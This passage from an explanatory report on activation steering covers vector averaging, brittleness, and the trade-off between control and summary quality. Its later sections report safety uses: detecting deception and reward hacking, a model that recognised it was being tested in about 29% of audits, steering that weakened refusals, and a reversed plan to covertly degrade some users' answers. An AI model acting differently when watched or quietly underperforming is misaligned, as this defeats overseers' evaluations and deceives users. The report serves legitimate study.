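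A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose n differences have the same length and every two of them have a cosine similarity of s. Their average then has a cosine similarity with each of them of

√( (1 + (n − 1)s) / n )

With 100 pairs and s = 0.6, this is 0.78, so the average represents every pair well. With s = 0.1, it is only 0.33, and the vector points mostly in directions unrelated to any given example. If a behavior has no consistent direction in the activations, adding more examples helps only up to a point. Hao (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found diminishing returns after about 80 examples, and reliable effects only on text similar to the examples.

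*Steering off Course* (2025) found similar problems in three other families of methods, all of which were "extremely brittle across models and tasks". Product developers would therefore have to test each vector on the model and the kinds of requests they intend to use it for, much as PPLM users had to find new settings for each model.

### Control against quality

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested steering on the summarization of conversations, news articles and scientific papers, a task closer to real use. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

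With the smallest Llama model, steering gave stronger control than prompting. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, ordinary summaries of news articles scored −0.08. A prompt that asked for an optimistic summary raised this to 0.27, while a steering vector raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective, because prompting improved more with size.

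Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but strong steering damaged it. The model first invented facts to fit the desired tone. At higher strengths, it repeated words associated with the vector, much as GPT-2 had repeated "experiment" under PPLM. Larger models could be steered more strongly before this happened, and Hao also found them more resistant to damage.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian also tried to make the summaries toxic, to see whether steering could override safety training. Moderate strengths had almost no effect. At high strengths, the models often fell into loops of toxic words instead of writing an abusive summary. Little can be concluded from this about steering away from toxicity, but it shows that when training has suppressed a behavior, a vector may fail to produce it except at strengths that also break the text.

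Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance. It gave stronger control than either method alone and required less steering strength. *Steer Like the LLM* likewise reports that adding steering to a prompt helped models follow instructions more accurately, although some became less coherent. Steering may therefore be more useful as an addition to prompting than as a replacement for it.

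### What AI developers use steering for

Developers could use steering during training, in tests before release or in a finished product. For training, the public evidence is about reading activations rather than changing them. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company used sparse autoencoder features to look for signs of deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training reward) in samples from reinforcement learning. This is a detection task, and activation-level methods did well at detection in AxBench. It is unclear whether developers also steer models during training.

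Anthropic used steering in pre-release tests of Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarizes another part of Anthropic's system card, reports internal signs that the model recognized it was being tested in about 29% of audit scenarios. Researchers therefore suppressed vectors associated with awareness of tests and monitoring. The model became more willing to cooperate with misuse, but its tendencies toward deception and power-seeking changed little. It still showed misaligned behavior less often than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

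Steering suits this purpose because telling the model in a prompt that it is not being tested could make it more suspicious. Testers can also accept some loss of quality that customers would not. The extra cooperation with misuse is harder to interpret. It may show how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, or the vectors may have weakened its refusals directly, as *Steering Externalities* (2026) found for vectors with harmless aims such as tidy formatting.

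The clearest documented plan to steer a deployed model dates from June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to the original announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic would make the model less effective in a narrow set of cases where users sought help developing frontier AI models. It would do this without telling them, using methods such as modified prompts and steering vectors. After strong criticism, the company reversed the decision within 48 hours and had Fable 5 switch visibly to a weaker model instead. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated June 11, records that an earlier version described the initial safeguards.

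Mowshowitz objected to the secrecy, not to steering itself. The announcement shows that a leading developer considered steering vectors practical enough for a product, but it does not show whether they changed any customer's answers before the reversal. It is also weak evidence that steering can match fine-tuning for ordinary use, because Anthropic wanted the model to be less helpful in these cases.
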